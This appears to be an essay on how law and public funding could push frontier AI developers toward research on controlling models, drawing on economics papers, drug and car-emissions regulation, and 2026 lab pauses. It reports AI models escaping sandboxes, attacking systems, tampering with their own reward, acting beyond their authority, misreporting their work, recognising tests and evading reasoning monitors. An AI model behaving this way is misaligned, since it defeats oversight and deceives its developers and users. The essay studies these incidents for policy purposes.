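Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety rules set in advance with lawsuits after the harm. Rules work better when a firm could not pay for all the damage it might cause or would probably never be sued, while lawsuits work better when the firm knows much more about the risks than the regulator does. Frontier AI developers fit both cases, which is an argument for setting the required result in advance and letting the developer choose the method.

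*Research and the Approval Process* (2019), by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, examines how strict an evaluator should be when a company pays for research to persuade it to approve a product. In their model, if evidence is expensive enough, society does better when the company itself decides on approval. *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), written with Marco Loseto, adds the option of withdrawing a product later and concludes that any approval requirement should be lenient. That conclusion suits a hosted model much better than an open-weight one, and it is not very reassuring where the first bad news could be a catastrophe.

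### Passing without learning control

The cheapest way to comply may be an output filter. According to the World Economic Forum paper, a red line will advance safety engineering only if complying with it is a real challenge that goes "well beyond simple output filters". The paper recommends requiring monitoring of the whole system, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability.

The return of Claude Fable 5 supports their worry. A new classifier was a sensible way to stop the one attack method that concerned officials, but building it did not require anyone to understand the model better.

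Some behaviours are harder to filter than others. Software can look for a real person's name next to an accusation of a crime, but the command that opens a file looks the same whether or not the user has permission to read it. A ban on hacking is therefore more likely to lead to research on control than a ban on defamation. The regulator could encourage more of this research by requiring good results from the model with its filters off.

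A developer can also train a model to do well in the situations the regulator tests. Anthropic now tests for the faults behind its models' break-ins, including with a badly configured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how they would behave in the real world. The company considers it an open research problem to build tests that represent how a model behaves in use. A regulator that published a fixed set of tests would make this problem worse.

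Another risk is that companies will avoid looking for faults. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, models firms that can choose how much to learn about their own products. Firms that must disclose what they find may learn less, because they can't keep quiet about bad results. Anthropic came across its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A company that could lose its main product over each discovery might search less widely.

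The law can reduce this problem by penalizing companies less for faults they report than for faults they hide. The Environmental Protection Agency has done this since the 1990s, waiving much of the penalty for polluters that find, disclose and correct their own violations. An AI regulator could do the same for faults that developers find in testing, while still requiring them to fix the faults before release.

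A strict duty may also lead a developer to keep a model in-house and profit from having it write the company's software. Some firms, like the start-up in the table, will be unable to pay for the research at all. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. Small developers would need to buy control methods from a supplier or use published ones.

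### Drug trials and car exhausts

The American drug law of 1962, which critics blame for delaying new medicines, also changed how companies test them. It required companies to show that a drug worked through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In a controlled trial, researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an established treatment, and compare the results. The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Upjohn defended its antibiotic combination Panalba by pointing to its wide use, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success was no substitute for controlled evidence.

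The law clearly made companies produce knowledge they had not produced before, but it did so by spreading an existing method, the randomised trial. British researchers had published a famous trial of this kind, of the antibiotic streptomycin, in 1948. AI developers have no equally well-established way to show that a model is under control.

Limits on car exhaust are a better precedent for a rule that requires something new. American carmakers had done little about pollution voluntarily. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No carmaker had a proven way to meet these limits. A company could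 be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold that didn't meet them.

Laws of this kind are called technology-forcing. The carmakers asked for more time. The Environmental Protection Agency refused, but a court ordered it to reconsider, and it gave them another year with weaker interim limits. Even the weaker limits led carmakers to fit most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust gas into less harmful substances. Jaegul Lee, Francisco Veloso and colleagues traced the industry's patents from 1970 to 1998 in *Forcing Technological Change* (2010) and concluded that the regulations had driven innovation by both carmakers and their suppliers. One supplier, Corning, developed the ceramic honeycomb at the centre of the converter, so carmakers did not have to invent everything themselves.

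The deadlines slipped badly. The full hydrocarbon limit applied only from 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981, and Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide limit. A government that sets an ambitious standard has to decide what to do when a large industry misses it, and closing General Motors was never a realistic threat. Officials would face the same difficulty with a model that millions of people use. They would also find compliance harder to measure. The Environmental Protection Agency could measure the grams of carbon monoxide a car emitted per mile, but nobody has a comparable unit for control.

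Even a good measurement did not stop companies from cheating. Volkswagen installed its test-detecting software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Earlier, in 1998, seven manufacturers of lorry engines settled American claims that software in about 1.3 million engines had weakened pollution controls during motorway driving.

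Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in Volkswagen's results by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The company gave misleading explanations for more than a year, and admitted the truth in September 2015 after officials refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The case therefore counts against a fixed laboratory test but partly in favour of approval before sale, because the refusal led to the admission. The European Union has since added on-road emissions tests. An AI regulator would need an equivalent, such as checking records of how a model behaves in real use.

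### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because of the model's behaviour, although no law required it to. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

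Jain described the decision as a trade-off between the model's persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, but the same trait can lead it to bypass an access control, and research on control has to solve problems like this.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work,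 showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on that cancelled model, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when the result was good enough. A legal duty would give at least that last decision to someone else.

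### Pauses and staff moves

OpenAI had already slowed its research in the summer. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down. But at the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models.

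On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced the new safeguards, a research model in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. Under the policy it had announced in August, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not rule out a critical breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again and had teams of AI agents attack the barriers around them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents' discoveries included new routes to the internet and ways of communicating between isolated tasks.

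Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

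Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the move alongside the company's response to break-ins by its models, but Anthropic says the effort began in April, before it knew of the break-ins. Its security team had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The effort missed tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

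Some of Anthropic's other work comes closer to what Russell predicted. In April the company stopped changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks, including some that a model could complete by cheating. It later trained a model on 80 flawed tasks as an experiment. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it also tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment identifies one cause of dangerous behaviour that a developer can look for and remove.

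In another project, Claude itself devised methods for correcting alignment failures. Anthropic reports encouraging results but warns that its tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the gains persist after extensive further training.

### From voluntary gates to legal ones

These events are good evidence that companies will sometimes stop a release or a training run even when doing so considerably harms their own interests. They also show that a developer's measurements of whether a model stays within its authority can be good enough to base a decision on. OpenAI was able to use a behavioural test before release, which critics who call such a test unworkable have to explain.

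The evidence is much weaker on whether a law would add anything. Most of the pauses came after a model had got out of its test environment or attacked somebody, whereas a pre-market duty is supposed to produce the research earlier. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public while the FTC was investigating the industry and Congress was considering several bills, so their conduct does not show what they would do if they had no reason to fear regulation. No one can tell how often developers released a model despite poor results, because such decisions rarely become news.

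A legal gate could also discourage the disclosures that make the voluntary one informative. Anthropic published its failed searches and flawed training tasks when no regulator could use them to refuse a licence. If a regulator could, Anthropic's lawyers might advise against publishing them.

Most of the work that followed the incidents concerned stronger isolation, better monitoring and cleaner training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, still organises the company's safeguards around containing models, testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour. This work makes today's models easier to control, so Russell's prediction about research on control looks plausible. But it does not replace those models with systems whose behaviour engineers can derive in advance, and a rule that companies can satisfy with better monitors would give them little reason to try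 to build such systems.

### Paying for the research directly

Congress could also fund research on control directly. Companies tend to spend too little on knowledge their competitors can copy, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A public grant avoids that problem and does not depend on a regulator catching violations.

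Russell asked for public research funding as well as rules. He told the senators that foundations and private individuals paid for most AI safety research, and that the National Science Foundation had only a small programme on safe learning systems. The programme had $20 million, part of it from a charitable foundation. He also described a proposal for an international body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics organisation, which could coordinate and fund research without needing a central laboratory.

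Publicly funded research has a good record in formal methods, the direction that language model companies have the least reason to pursue. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system core worked at a research centre funded largely by the Australian government. The Pentagon's research agency later paid for engineers to install seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who were given access to one part of the helicopter's software could not reach the flight controls from there.

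A weakness of grants is that no developer has to use the results. University researchers also rarely have a frontier model to study or the computing power to train one. Only Anthropic's own staff could have found the flaws in its training tasks, however much Congress had spent on outside research. A statute could require developers to give approved researchers access, but the companies would object that this exposed their trade secrets.

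A duty and public funding would probably work better together than separately. The duty would give companies a reason to adopt a method, and the funding would pay for methods that no single company would develop for its competitors' benefit. The money could come from a levy on developers. At 0.1 percent of revenue, a company with $70 billion in annual revenue would pay $70 million a year, three and a half times the budget of the science foundation's programme. If the results were public, the start-up in the invented example would not need $400 million for its own research and would pay only to apply what others had discovered.
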